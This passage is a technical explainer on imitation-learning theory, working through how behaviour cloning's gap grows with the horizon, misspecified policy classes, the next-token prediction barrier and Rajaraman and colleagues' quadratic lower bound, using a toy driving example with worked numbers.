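For a fixed $p$, the expected gap shrinks quickly as recordings are added, falling to about 0.025 with 299 recordings instead of 99. The hardest value of $p$ for a given $N$ is $1/(N+1)$, which is 0.01 when $N = 99$, because a more common start would probably appear in the recordings and a rarer one would seldom matter. If $p$ takes its hardest value for each $N$, the expected gap shrinks only in proportion to $1/N$.

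No way of guessing avoids this loss. Suppose the problem has two versions, one in which turning is correct at the car park and one in which going straight is. Recordings that all start at the fork are equally likely in both. Given such recordings, any offline learner's chances of being wrong in the two versions add up to 1, so in at least one version it is wrong at least half of the time. The variation therefore gives a small lower bound for every offline learner that does not know where the actions lead, which the original example cannot do.

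The bound grows with $H$ rather than $H^2$. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps, with the same $p$ and $N$, raises the expected gap from 0.18 to 0.37. The conversion bound is still nearly tight. At 100 steps, a learner that guesses wrongly disagrees with the expert on a fraction $p/H = 0.0001$ of decisions, so $H^2\varepsilon$ is 1, and the actual gap is 0.99. But the learner can be ignorant of the expert's action only at the first step, so $\varepsilon$ halves when the horizon doubles, as it did for the constructed policy with a fixed 10% error at the fork.

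To get a squared term, the learner must face fresh uncertainty at every step. Suppose that every drive starts on the main road, and that at each step there is a 1% chance of roadworks, independent of the other steps. The correct way round is different at each step, so a recording of roadworks at step 12 is no help at step 13. A wrong choice forfeits that step's reward and all later rewards. With 99 recordings, the chance of a wrong choice at any given step, if the learner is still on the road, is

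$$0.01 \times 0.99^{99} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.0018.$$

The expected total reward lost is about 8.8 over 100 steps and 33 over 200 steps, so doubling the horizon now nearly quadruples the loss.

Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) explain their own lower bound in the same way. At each step, the learner has a chance of order $|S|/N$ of being in a state where it has not seen the expert's action. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is then about $|S|t/N$, and after a mistake it loses 1 at each step. Summing over the $H$ steps gives a loss of order $|S|H^2/N$.

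## Policy classes that cannot represent the expert

In most of the problems so far, enough recordings would bring the gap to zero, because the policy class contained a policy that copied them. The best defence of Ross and Bagnell's example drops the assumption that the class contains such a policy. If every policy in the class has some supervised error $\varepsilon$ that no amount of data removes, training will return a policy with that error, and the conversion bound describes a gap that could actually occur.

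*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* divides the gap between learner and expert into three parts. Optimisation error arises when training fails to find the best policy in the class, and finite-sample error arises from having too few recordings. The remainder is misspecification error, which neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce. It can arise because a self-driving car does not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction, or because a humanoid robot's body differs from a person's. Robots of the same make also differ from one another as their parts wear.

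### Two policies that no recording can separate

Suppose the car's steering sometimes sticks on the sharp turn at the fork, so that every policy in the class goes straight there with probability $H\varepsilon$. As before, $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so this happens on 10% of drives. Suppose also that turning on the side road brings the car back to the main road one step later. The class has two members, which differ only on the side road:

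- Policy A turns there, as the expert would.
- Policy B goes straight and stays there until the episode ends. This is the policy that Ross and Bagnell constructed.

A loses one step's reward when it misses the turn, so its gap is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. B loses 99 times as much, so its gap is 9.9.

The recordings contain only the fork and the main road, where A and B behave identically. Both disagree with the expert at a rate of 0.001, and both give each recording a probability of 0.9. Any training loss calculated from the recordings is therefore the same for both, however many recordings the learner has.

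This alone doesn't prove a universal lower bound, since a learner could happen to prefer A. As with the car park in the previous section, a second version of the problem closes the loophole. In the second version, going straight on the side road leads back to the main road and turning keeps the car there, so B has the gap of 0.1 and A has the gap of 9.9. The recordings look the same in both versions. However an offline learner chooses between A and B, its expected gaps in the two versions average

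$$\frac{0.1 + 9.9}{2} = 5 = \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\varepsilon,$$

so in at least one version its expected gap is 5 or more. The number of recordings $N$ does not appear in this bound. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, doubling the horizon quadruples it. This is the kind of result that people often credit to the 2010 example, but it needs the restricted class and the second version as well as the three states.

### Which learners escape

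The bound covers offline learners that don't know where the actions lead and must output a policy from the class. Relaxing any of these conditions can help.

An offline learner that may output any policy can copy the recording and have a gap of zero, provided that the 10% error came from the software and not from the steering. Even with bad steering, the learner could toss a coin at each step on the side road. It would then get back after about two steps on average in either version, for a gap of about 0.2. This works only because a wrong choice on the side road is reversible. If a wrong choice led to a dead end, the learner would make it half of the time, and the expected gap would be 5 again.

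A learner that can drive the car, or knows the dynamics, can compare where A and B spend their time. In the first version A spends 0.1% of its steps on the side road and B spends 9.9%, while the expert spends none, so the learner picks A without seeing a reward. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* turns this idea into an algorithm called STILE, which needs to know the dynamics. It looks for the policy whose frequencies of states and actions are closest to those in the recordings. For a discounted problem with a finite class, its gap is at most

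$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\big\lVert d^{\pi} - d^{\pi^*}\big\rVert_1$$

plus a term that shrinks as recordings accumulate. Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions under policy $\pi$, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of the horizon, so the bound grows linearly. The distance is 0.004 for A and 0.2 for B.

STILE compares every pair of policies, which is easy with two policies but infeasible with a neural network. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* also cites a result showing that no method is efficient on every problem. With 30 binary decisions, there is a class of about a billion policies that doesn't include the expert, and any algorithm that gets within 1/4 of optimal for this class needs on the order of a billion queries to a simulator or to an oracle that scores actions for the expert.

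To make learning more efficient, engineers can let the learner practise from states in the expert's recordings. The paper proves that the loss from misspecification then grows only linearly with the horizon, as long as, at the expert's states, the class can improve on its own policies almost as well as an unrestricted policy could. But tuning the policy only at recorded states would not separate A from B, because no recording contains the side road. The paper recommends adding states from a weaker demonstrator whom the learner can imitate. For example, a robot that can't jump high enough to dunk a basketball gains little from practising next to the rim and might do better to practise a layup.

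Finally, a learner can ask the expert what to do on the side road, as DAgger does. Ross and colleagues bound a policy's gap by $\mu H\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error on the states that the policy itself reaches. The recoverability $\mu$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Here $\mu = 1$, because the expert returns from the side road in one step. A's error on its own states is 0.001, so the bound is 0.1, exactly its gap.

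If there is no way back from the side road, A and B both have a gap of 9.9, and so does anything else that steers the same way.

### Easy, hard and "Goldilocks" problems

The two-member example is extreme because the expert never visits the state where the policies differ. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) sorted imitation problems by whether the policy class contains the expert and how fully the expert covers the states the learner visits. They assumed unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the class.

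In the easy regime the class contains the expert, and collecting more data brings $\varepsilon$ to zero. In the hard regime the class does not contain the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Between them is what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime: the class does not contain the expert, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. To measure this coverage they use the density ratio $C$, the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does. For a policy with supervised error $\varepsilon$ they prove

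$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min\big(HC\mu\varepsilon,\; H^2\varepsilon\big).$$

The first term holds because the policy's error rate on its own states is at most $C$ times its error rate on the expert's states, and each error worsens performance by at most $\mu$. If the policy reaches a state that the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound remains.

Adding wind to the three-state problem puts it in the Goldilocks regime. Suppose that on 1% of drives a gust pushes the car onto the side road at the fork, whatever the driver does. The recordings now show the expert turning there. Suppose too that B steers slightly better than A and misses the turn at the fork on 8% of drives, compared with 10% for A.

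| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements per recording | 0.10 | 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09 |
| Density ratio $C$ | about 11 | about 880 |
| Bound on the gap | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| Actual gap | 0.1 | 8.8 |

A learner that minimises disagreements with the expert picks B, even with unlimited data. B is always wrong on the side road, but the expert is there so rarely that this adds only 0.01 to B's disagreement count.

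Spencer and colleagues propose weighting each disagreement by how much more often the learner visits that state than the expert does. For B, a disagreement on the side road would count about 880 times. This raises B's total from 0.09 to about 8.9 per drive, so the learner picks A. Estimating the weights requires a simulator as well as the recordings, but doesn't require asking the expert anything more. If $\varepsilon$ is now the weighted error and $\gamma$ the error in the weights, the gap is at most $H\mu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$.

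Spencer and colleagues conclude that quadratic growth is inevitable in the hard regime unless the learner can keep consulting the expert. This is too strong for the two-member example, where a simulator is enough to rule out B. It holds for a harsher variant in which the two choices on the side road lead to two new roads, neither of them in the recordings, and only one earns a reward. By driving there, the learner can find out where each road goes but not which one the expert would want.

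Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real tasks are in the Goldilocks regime. Their example is a car that learns from recordings in which the driver's previous action nearly always predicts the next one. The learner comes to rely on the previous action, so once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Its average error on the recordings is small, but most of the errors come where they do the most harm.

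The benchmarks of the time did not show this. Spencer and colleagues trained expert policies by reinforcement learning on standard control tasks, from balancing a pole to making simulated animals run, and cloned each one from 25 trajectories. These are their average scores over seven random seeds:

| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 |
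| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 |
| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4487 ± 164 | 4605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 |

The clone's average lies within the expert's margin in five of the seven tasks and just below it in Hopper and Walker2d. The largest gap is in Ant, where the clone scored a fifth less than the expert, but the margins there are very wide. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which other researchers had found behaviour cloning weak, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different model classes.

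They took this as a fault in the benchmarks, which were all in the easy regime. The experts and learners were both neural networks, and the learners had enough capacity to copy the experts. The braking problem may have appeared in one variation, where the learner also received its previous action as an input. The average score fell from 5349 to 4451 on Walker2d and from 3353 to 2919 on Ant. The drop on Ant is small compared with the variation between runs. The drop on Walker2d is larger than the original clone's margin of 634 but within the new clone's margin of 1491.

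### Two ways to measure the misfit

So far $\varepsilon$ has measured how badly a class fits the expert, averaged over steps. Foster and colleagues show that the choice to average over steps affects whether the horizon appears in a guarantee.

If the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, the gap between its expected total reward and the expert's can be as large as $RH\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the maximum total reward and $H$ is the horizon. This quantity grows with $H$ even when $R$ is fixed.

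The stronger measure compares whole trajectories. Let $P^{\pi}(\tau)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces trajectory $\tau$. The chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2\big(P^{\pi^*} \,\|\, P^{\pi}\big) = \sum_\tau \frac{P^{\pi^*}(\tau)^2}{P^{\pi}(\tau)} - 1$$

is zero if the two distributions match, and it is large if the expert often produces trajectories that the policy rarely does. For behaviour cloning that maximises likelihood (the log-loss), Foster and colleagues bound the distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions by a term that shrinks with $N$ plus the smallest chi-squared divergence in the class. No factor of $H$ multiplies the second term.

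The guarantee has no factor of $H$ because the divergence already reflects every chance to go wrong during the drive, as the three-state example shows. The expert always produces the same trajectory, and A and B (in the version without wind) each produce it with probability $1 - H\varepsilon = 0.9$. The divergence is therefore $1/0.9 - 1 \approx 0.11$ for both. If the horizon doubles while $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.001, the divergence rises to 0.25.

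The chi-squared divergence can also be infinite for a nearly perfect policy. If the policy gives zero probability to something the expert does once in a thousand drives, one term of the sum has a zero denominator. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses a milder measure of whole trajectories, the chance that a policy deviates from the expert at any point. It takes the larger of two such chances to allow for a change in dynamics after training, and its learner may abstain. When the dynamics stay the same, A and B both score 0.1 on a measure of this kind.

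### The next-token prediction barrier

Language models are a natural place to look for misspecification, since no model of limited size can reproduce the distribution of all text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), by Rohatgi, Block, Huang, Krishnamurthy and Foster, asks how close a learner can get to the best policy in its class. The paper measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions,

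$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P, Q) = \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

which is never more than 2. The goal is a guarantee of the form

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \;\lesssim\; C_{\mathrm{apx}} \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \;+\; \text{a term that vanishes as } N \text{ grows}.$$

The approximation factor $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ limits how much worse the learner may be than the best policy, measured in squared distance. When total reward is at most 1, the performance gap is at most on the order of the unsquared distance, so a factor of $H$ in $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ becomes a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ in the guarantee on reward. For example, if the best policy's squared distance is 0.0001, an approximation factor of 1 limits the loss to about 0.01, and a factor of 100 limits it to about 0.1.

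When the class contains the expert, maximising likelihood has no such dependence on the horizon. When it doesn't, long episodes can make the log-loss prefer the wrong policy. For example, suppose that drives have 100 steps, that one drive in 1,000 is in fog, and that the class again has two members:

- Policy F copies the expert perfectly in clear weather, but in fog it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 1/10.
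- Policy G copies the expert except at the first step of every drive, where it takes the expert's action with probability 0.85.

F is much closer to the expert, with a squared distance of 0.002 against 0.156 for G. But F's log-loss is $100 \times \ln 10 \approx 230$ on each foggy drive, which is 0.23 per drive when averaged over all drives. G's log-loss is only 0.16 per drive, so with plenty of data the learner picks G, whose squared distance is 78 times F's. If drives had 10 steps, F's average loss would be 0.023 and the learner would pick F.

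The paper proves that this can happen in general. If no action is more than $W$ times as likely under the expert as under any policy in the class, the log-loss has an approximation factor of about $H \log W$, with a further factor that depends on how reliably the guarantee must hold. Without a limit on $W$, the approximation factor can be infinite. Two changes improve the guarantee, but neither removes the factor of $H$. Training on several separate portions of the data and choosing among the resulting policies removes the reliability factor. In distillation, where the learner can see the expert's probabilities, mixing them into the learner's own removes the need for a limit on $W$.

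#### What unlimited computation allows

With unlimited computation, a learner that has only recordings can achieve a constant factor at any horizon. It can use the $\rho$-estimator, a recent statistical tool that compares each policy with every other policy in the class, recording by recording, and chooses the one whose worst comparison is best. With this method, unlike the log-loss, one recording can change a comparison by at most 1 point. Over 1,000 drives, F loses 1 point to G on the foggy drive but gains about 41 in total on the 999 clear ones, so the method picks F. The method is impractical for large models because it searches over pairs of policies and computes a product of $H$ probabilities for each recording.

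This is consistent with the lower bound for A and B. The two are equally far from the expert in Hellinger distance, since both follow the expert's trajectory on 90% of drives, so a learner with a perfect approximation factor could still return either one. The distance allows for the least favourable rewards, and under some rewards A would lose as much as B, for instance if the whole payoff depended on taking the right road at the fork. For a language model, allowing for the worst case loses little, because the state contains all the text so far and a wrong token stays in it. In problems of that type, the largest gap in expected reward, over all reward functions with a total of at most 1, is exactly the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities.

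#### What every next-token objective must suffer

The log-loss adds up a separate loss for each step. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* proves that using a different loss per step cannot avoid the factor of $H$. The theorem applies to any learner that fixes its rules in order, choosing the rule for step $h$ from the expert's rules up to step $h$ and its own earlier rules. The learner knows these expert rules exactly, so the factor does not come from limited data. There is a problem and a policy class such that, for every learner of this type, some expert makes the learner's expected squared distance at least of order $H$ times the smallest in the class. The theorem does not cover every algorithm, but it does cover some interactive methods, such as forward training.

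Two conditions make the theorem weaker than it may sound. The class has a separate set of rules for each step, whereas language models use the same weights throughout. And the best policy in the construction is at a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the expert. For 100 steps that is about $10^{-30}$, so a learner could be 100 times worse and nobody would notice. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee for such methods, but it does not exhibit a visible loss. For the plain log-loss the evidence is stronger, since the paper also gives classes in which the best policy has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ and the log-loss returns one whose squared distance is of order $H\varepsilon^2$, up to a constant. (Here $\varepsilon$ measures distance between trajectory distributions, not disagreement per step.)

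#### What efficient algorithms can do

There might be an algorithm between the impractical method and the per-step losses that is fast and has a small factor. The paper studies this possibility for a simplified language model that scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. For this model, a version of log-loss training runs in polynomial time and has a factor of order $H$ when the scores and the vocabulary are bounded.

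Doing *much* better is probably infeasible. If Learning Parity with Noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as researchers assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, or any factor up to $e^{(\log H)^{1-c}}$ for a fixed $c > 0$, when there are at least as many features as steps. These factors grow more slowly than any power of $H$, so the result doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$. It also doesn't apply to a learner that can see the expert's probabilities.

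For models with a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm can lower the factor from order $H$ to order $H/K$ by learning the sequence in blocks of $K$ tokens, using a relaxed form of the $\rho$-estimator within each block. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed $K$, but the running time rises steeply as $K$ grows. Choosing $K = H^{1/3}$ gives a factor of order $H^{2/3}$ and a running time that grows roughly like $e^{H^{2/3}}$. When $H = 1{,}000$, this choice lowers the factor from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants.

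## A hard problem for every learner

The lower bound for policies A and B depended on a class that could not copy the expert. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues proved a quadratic lower bound without that restriction. Their learner may output any policy and compute for as long as it likes. All it lacks is data. Theorem 6.1 in the preprint of their paper states that for every learning algorithm there is a decision problem, with a deterministic expert, on which

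$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\ge\; c\,\min\Big\{H,\; \frac{|S|H^2}{N}\Big\}.$$

The expectation averages over the recordings the learner might receive, and $c$ is a positive constant that does not depend on the algorithm, $H$, $N$ or $|S|$. In the published version, Rajaraman and colleagues add that such a problem exists for any number of states and actions, provided there are at least three states and two actions.

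### Building the problem

The roadworks example, in which a rare obstacle could appear at any step and the right way round it was different each time, is the smallest case of their construction. The general case has many kinds of obstacle. Picture a road with ten of them, such as a fallen tree, a flood and a stray cow. With the ordinary road and a ditch, that makes 12 states. What the driver meets at each step is random:

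- each hazard has probability $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of recordings the learner will get;
- the ordinary road has the remaining probability, $1 - (|S|-2)/(N+1)$;
- the ditch has probability zero, so a driver gets there only by making a mistake.

In every state except the ditch, the expert's action earns a reward of 1, and the next state is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Any other action earns nothing and puts the car in the ditch, where it stays without reward until the episode ends. The expert never makes a mistake, so it earns a total of $H$.

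The expert's action, which is the correct one, is chosen at random for each state and each step independently, with every available action equally likely. Knowing how to pass a fallen tree at step 12 therefore doesn't help with a flood at step 12 or a fallen tree at step 13.

The learner may know almost everything about this set-up, including the list of hazards, their probabilities and the fact that coin tosses chose the expert's actions. Only the results of the tosses are hidden. (A learner that knew the transitions could read off the results, because the wrong action is the one that leads to the ditch. For learners with that knowledge, Rajaraman and colleagues have an algorithm whose gap is at most of order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$.)

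### Why every learner loses

The argument follows one step of the drive and then adds up the steps.

1. A given hazard is absent from all $N$ recordings at a given step with probability
$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{N+1}\Big)^N = \frac{1}{(1 + 1/N)^N} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37,$$
because $(1+1/N)^N$ never exceeds $e$.
2. There are $|S|-2$ hazards, and each one comes up in a new drive with probability $1/(N+1)$. If the learner is still on the road, its chance of meeting an unseen hazard at that step is therefore at least $\frac{|S|-2}{e(N+1)}$.
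3. At an unseen hazard the learner has to guess. The recordings would have been equally likely whichever way that coin had landed, so they contain no information about it. The guess is wrong with probability $1 - 1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, and no clever rule for guessing changes this. The chance of a wrong choice at each step is thus at least
$$q = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\frac{|S|-2}{e(N+1)}.$$
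4. The hazards and the coin tosses at one step are independent of those at other steps. The learner earns the reward at step $t$ only if it has chosen correctly at every step up to $t$, which has probability at most $(1-q)^t$. Averaged over the coin tosses, its expected gap is at least
$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(1 - (1-q)^t\big) \;\approx\; q\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2},$$
where the approximation holds as long as $qH$ is small.

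Since $q$ is of order $|S|/N$, the gap is of order $|S|H^2/N$.

This is an average over all the experts that the coin could have produced, whereas the theorem is about a single problem. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so for each learner there is at least one expert whose gap is at least as large as the average. That expert may be different for different learners.

Rajaraman and colleagues use a cruder estimate for the last part of the sum. They count only the unseen hazards that the learner meets in the first half of the episode, and subtract half of the episode's reward for each wrong guess. This weakens their bound by a factor of about two, which does not matter for a theorem with an unspecified constant.

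### Ten hazards and 10,000 recordings

With ten hazards, two actions and $N = 10{,}000$, each hazard appears at a given step in just under one recording on average. A 100-step drive has 1,000 combinations of hazard and step, and about 368 of them appear in no recording. The learner knows the correct action everywhere else.

| | $H = 100$ | $H = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong choice at each step | 0.000184 | 0.000184 |
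| Chance of ending in the ditch | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Average loss on the drives that do | 51 | 101 |
| Expected gap | 0.92 | 3.65 |

The approximation $qH(H+1)/2$ gives 0.93 and 3.70. More than 98% of the 100-step drives are perfect, and the whole gap comes from the rest. Doubling the length of a drive doubles both the number of chances to go wrong and the average number of steps a wrong choice wastes, so the gap roughly quadruples.

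These are the smallest average gaps that any learner can achieve on this family of problems, and behaviour cloning achieves them. A learner that ignored some of the expert's recorded actions could only do worse. Having more actions to choose from makes guesses less accurate. With ten actions instead of two, a guess is wrong 90% of the time and the 100-step gap rises to about 1.65. However many actions there are, the gap stays below twice its two-action value.

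The growth is quadratic only while mistakes are rare. With 100 recordings instead of 10,000, and the hazard probability set to 1/101 to match, the learner loses about 55 of the 100 units of reward on a 100-step drive and about 148 of 200 on a 200-step drive. Doubling the horizon less than triples the loss, because most of the longer drives end in the ditch. This is why the bound contains a minimum with $H$.

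### Why asking the expert does not help here

Theorem 6.1 also covers a learner that trains interactively. This learner drives for $N$ episodes itself, instead of receiving $N$ recordings, and can ask the expert for the correct action in any state it reaches. It may change its policy between episodes, as DAgger does.

In many problems this would be a great advantage, since the learner could visit the states its mistakes lead to and ask how to recover. Here every mistake leads to the ditch, where recovery is impossible and there is no hazard to ask about. If the learner disobeys the expert at step 30, it learns nothing useful from the remaining 70 steps. It learns the most by following the expert's advice at every step, which gives it $N$ expert trajectories, the same as an offline learner. The calculation above therefore still applies, and the gap is still 0.92.

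The interactive learner is limited by which situations it can ask about, not by how many questions it can ask. In 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, it can ask a million questions, but it only has to learn 1,100 correct actions: one for the ordinary road and one for each of the ten hazards, at each of the 100 steps. A learner that could ask about any situation, without having to be in it, could learn the expert's whole policy in 1,100 questions. The interactive learner cannot make a hazard appear, so it has to wait for each one to appear at each step.

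DAgger's own guarantee, $\mu H\varepsilon$, is consistent with this. Even the expert earns nothing from the ditch, so the recoverability $\mu$ is $H$ and the guarantee is again $H^2\varepsilon$. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, starts from this negative result.

### Behaviour cloning matches the bound

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning has an expected gap of at most order $|S|H^2/N$ on *every* problem with a deterministic expert and finitely many states. The lower bound is therefore not too low, because at least one real algorithm does not do much worse.

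The proof uses the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the outcomes that did not appear in $N$ samples from a distribution. This is the chance that the next draw will be something new. For example, if a bag contains 90% red balls, 6% blue and 4% green, and five draws give four reds and a blue, the missing mass is 0.04.

For a learner that copies the recordings, the relevant distribution is that of the expert's states at a given step. The learner can disagree with the expert only in states that no recording reached at that step, so its chance of disagreeing is at most the total probability of those states, which is the missing mass. A state with probability $p$ is absent from all $N$ recordings with probability $(1-p)^N$, so on average it adds $p(1-p)^N$ to the missing mass.

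As with the car park, the hardest value of $p$ is $1/(N+1)$. With $N = 10{,}000$, a state with that probability adds 0.000037, while a state of probability 1/1,000 adds about 0.00000005 and one of probability 1/1,000,000 adds about 0.000001. Each hazard in the construction is therefore as harmful as a single state can be with that many recordings.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that $p(1-p)^N$ is never more than $4/(9N)$. (One can improve $4/9$ to $1/e$, but this changes little.) Adding up the states bounds the expected supervised error by $\tfrac{4}{9}|S|/N$, and Ross and Bagnell's conversion bound then gives

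$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\le\; \frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{|S|H^2}{N}.$$

The 2020 result relies on the 2010 theorem. No analysis can remove the theorem's factor of $H^2$ when there are finitely many states and nothing else is known about the problem, because Theorem 6.1 gives a lower bound of the same order.

For the ten hazards and 100 steps, the upper bound is 5.3 and the true gap is 0.92. The bound is higher mostly because it treats every guess as wrong and every mistake as if it came at the first step. Each assumption roughly doubles the bound.

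Behaviour cloning's worst case in this setting is therefore optimal, up to a constant factor, among both offline and interactive algorithms. This is true however the cloned policy acts in states it has not seen, because the upper bound holds for every policy that copies the recordings.

An engineer with one set of recordings might want a guarantee for that set and not only for the average. Rajaraman and colleagues provide one, using the fact that the missing mass seldom strays far above its mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most of order

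$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N} + \frac{\sqrt{|S|}\,H^2\log(H/\delta)}{N}.$$

The second term comes from requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability. It grows more slowly with the number of states than the first term, but the constants in the proof make it the larger of the two in small problems. For 100 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, it is larger until there are about 2,600 states. For the road with ten hazards, the guarantee is 84 out of a possible 100, which is too weak to be of much use.

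### Experts who randomise

The lower bound applies to randomising experts as well, because a deterministic expert is a special case. The upper bound is harder to extend.

The obvious approach is again to bound the supervised error and multiply by $H^2$. For an expert who randomises, the supervised error measures the distance between two distributions over actions, which shrinks slowly with more data. Even with a single state, Rajaraman and colleagues note, this distance is of order $\sqrt{|A|/N}$. For example, after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads is still typically about half a percentage point away from 50%. The conversion bound would therefore suggest that randomising experts are far harder to imitate than deterministic ones.

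They avoid the conversion bound and directly analyse MIMIC-EMP, their name for the learner described earlier that copies the observed proportions of actions. Its expected gap is at most of order

$$\frac{|S|H^2\log N}{N},$$

with no dependence on the number of actions.

As before, the proof replaces this learner with a simpler policy that repeats the first recorded action at each state and step, so only drives that reach an unseen state add to the expected loss. To bound the chance of such a drive, the proof treats the expert as if it had drawn all its random choices in advance. These choices form a table with a list of actions for each state and step, and the expert works down each list while making the recordings. A hypothetical policy that always uses the first action on each list earns on average exactly what the expert earns, and it agrees with the simpler policy except in unseen states.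 The gap is therefore at most $H$ times the chance that the hypothetical policy reaches an unseen state.

The factor of $\log N$ enters in the last step. For a deterministic expert, whether a new drive reaches a state is independent of whether the recordings contain it, so the two probabilities multiply to give $p(1-p)^N$. Here the imaginary policy and the recordings are not independent because they share the same table, so Rajaraman and colleagues instead use the smaller of $p$ and $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $\log(N)/N$. With 10,000 recordings, the logarithm is about 9. Their lower bound has no such factor, so the two bounds do not quite match for randomising experts.

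This result is also an average over all possible recordings. For a particular learner, the gain or loss from copying a slightly wrong proportion typically shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$.

### The two claims side by side

In their abstract, Ross and Bagnell describe "a regret bound that grows quadratically in the time horizon". This is a statement about the guarantee, and their example proves that the guarantee is tight. With its quantifiers written out, the example establishes that for every horizon $H$ and every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $1/H$,

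$$\exists\ \text{problem}\;\; \exists\ \hat\pi \text{ with supervised error } \varepsilon:\quad J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = H(H-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

Theorem 6.1 establishes that for every $H$, every $N$ and every number of states from three upwards,

$$\forall\ \text{algorithm}\;\; \exists\ \text{problem}:\quad J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \ge c\min\Big\{H, \frac{|S|H^2}{N}\Big\}.$$

| | Three-state example (2010) | Theorem 6.1 (2020) |
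|---|---|---|
| What comes first | a problem | an algorithm |
| What one then chooses | a bad policy for that problem | a hard problem for that algorithm |
| Where $\varepsilon$ comes from | assumption | missing data |
| Role of $N$ | none | the bound shrinks as $N$ grows |
| Gap of behaviour cloning | zero after one recording | of order $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$, until it reaches order $H$ |

The 2010 example sets $\varepsilon = 0.001$ by assumption, but any learner that copies the recording has a supervised error of zero. On the road with ten hazards, where $\varepsilon$ is not chosen in advance, every offline learner with 10,000 recordings has an expected supervised error of at least 0.000184, averaged over the coin tosses. To reach 0.0001 on the hardest hazards, an offline learner would need about 18,400 recordings.

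This error also stays the same when the horizon doubles, since the chance of meeting an unseen hazard is the same at every step. In the three-state example, doubling the horizon halved the error of a policy with a fixed chance of going wrong at the fork. The results differ because this construction uses a separate coin for each step, and it would not work against an expert known to use one rule throughout.

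The example needs both the hazards, which make errors unavoidable, and the ditch, which makes an error lose more than one step's reward. If a wrong choice lost only that step's reward, the gap produced by the ten hazards would grow linearly, from about 0.018 over 100 steps to 0.037 over 200. If there were a ditch but no hazards, the learner could learn everything it needed from a single recording.

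The ditch by itself is an old device. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) calls a problem of this shape CLIFF, describes it as folklore, and contrasts it with LOOP, in which the learner can reach a state where it has never seen the expert act and keep making errors there. The paper uses CLIFF to prove a result with the same quantifiers as the 2010 example: for learners that try to match the expert on a range of possible reward functions, there is a problem, an expert and a policy with matching error $\varepsilon$ whose gap is at least of order $H\varepsilon$. This shows that the paper's linear conversion bound is tight, but leaves open how small $\varepsilon$ can be after $N$ recordings. Comparing $H\varepsilon$ with $|S|H^2/N$ therefore does not show that such learners avoid the bound in Theorem 6.1.

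### "Universal" still means worst case

The theorem shows that there is a hard problem for every algorithm, but an algorithm can still do well on nearly every problem that anyone would want to use it for.

The hard problem changes with $N$. With 10,000 recordings, each hazard has a probability of 1/10,001. If the hazards stay the same and the learner gets 100,000 recordings, nearly every hazard will appear at every step, and the gap falls from 0.92 to about 0.0001. The theorem's lower bound falls only by a factor of ten because it applies to a new problem with rarer hazards, where the gap is 0.093. No single problem in the construction has a gap that keeps shrinking as slowly as $1/N$.

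Hard experts are common within the construction, though the family of problems is itself unusual. For example, a learner that always steers left at an unseen hazard has no gap if the expert also steers left at every hazard, but for about 95% of the experts that the coin could produce, its expected gap over 100 steps is between 0.86 and 0.99.

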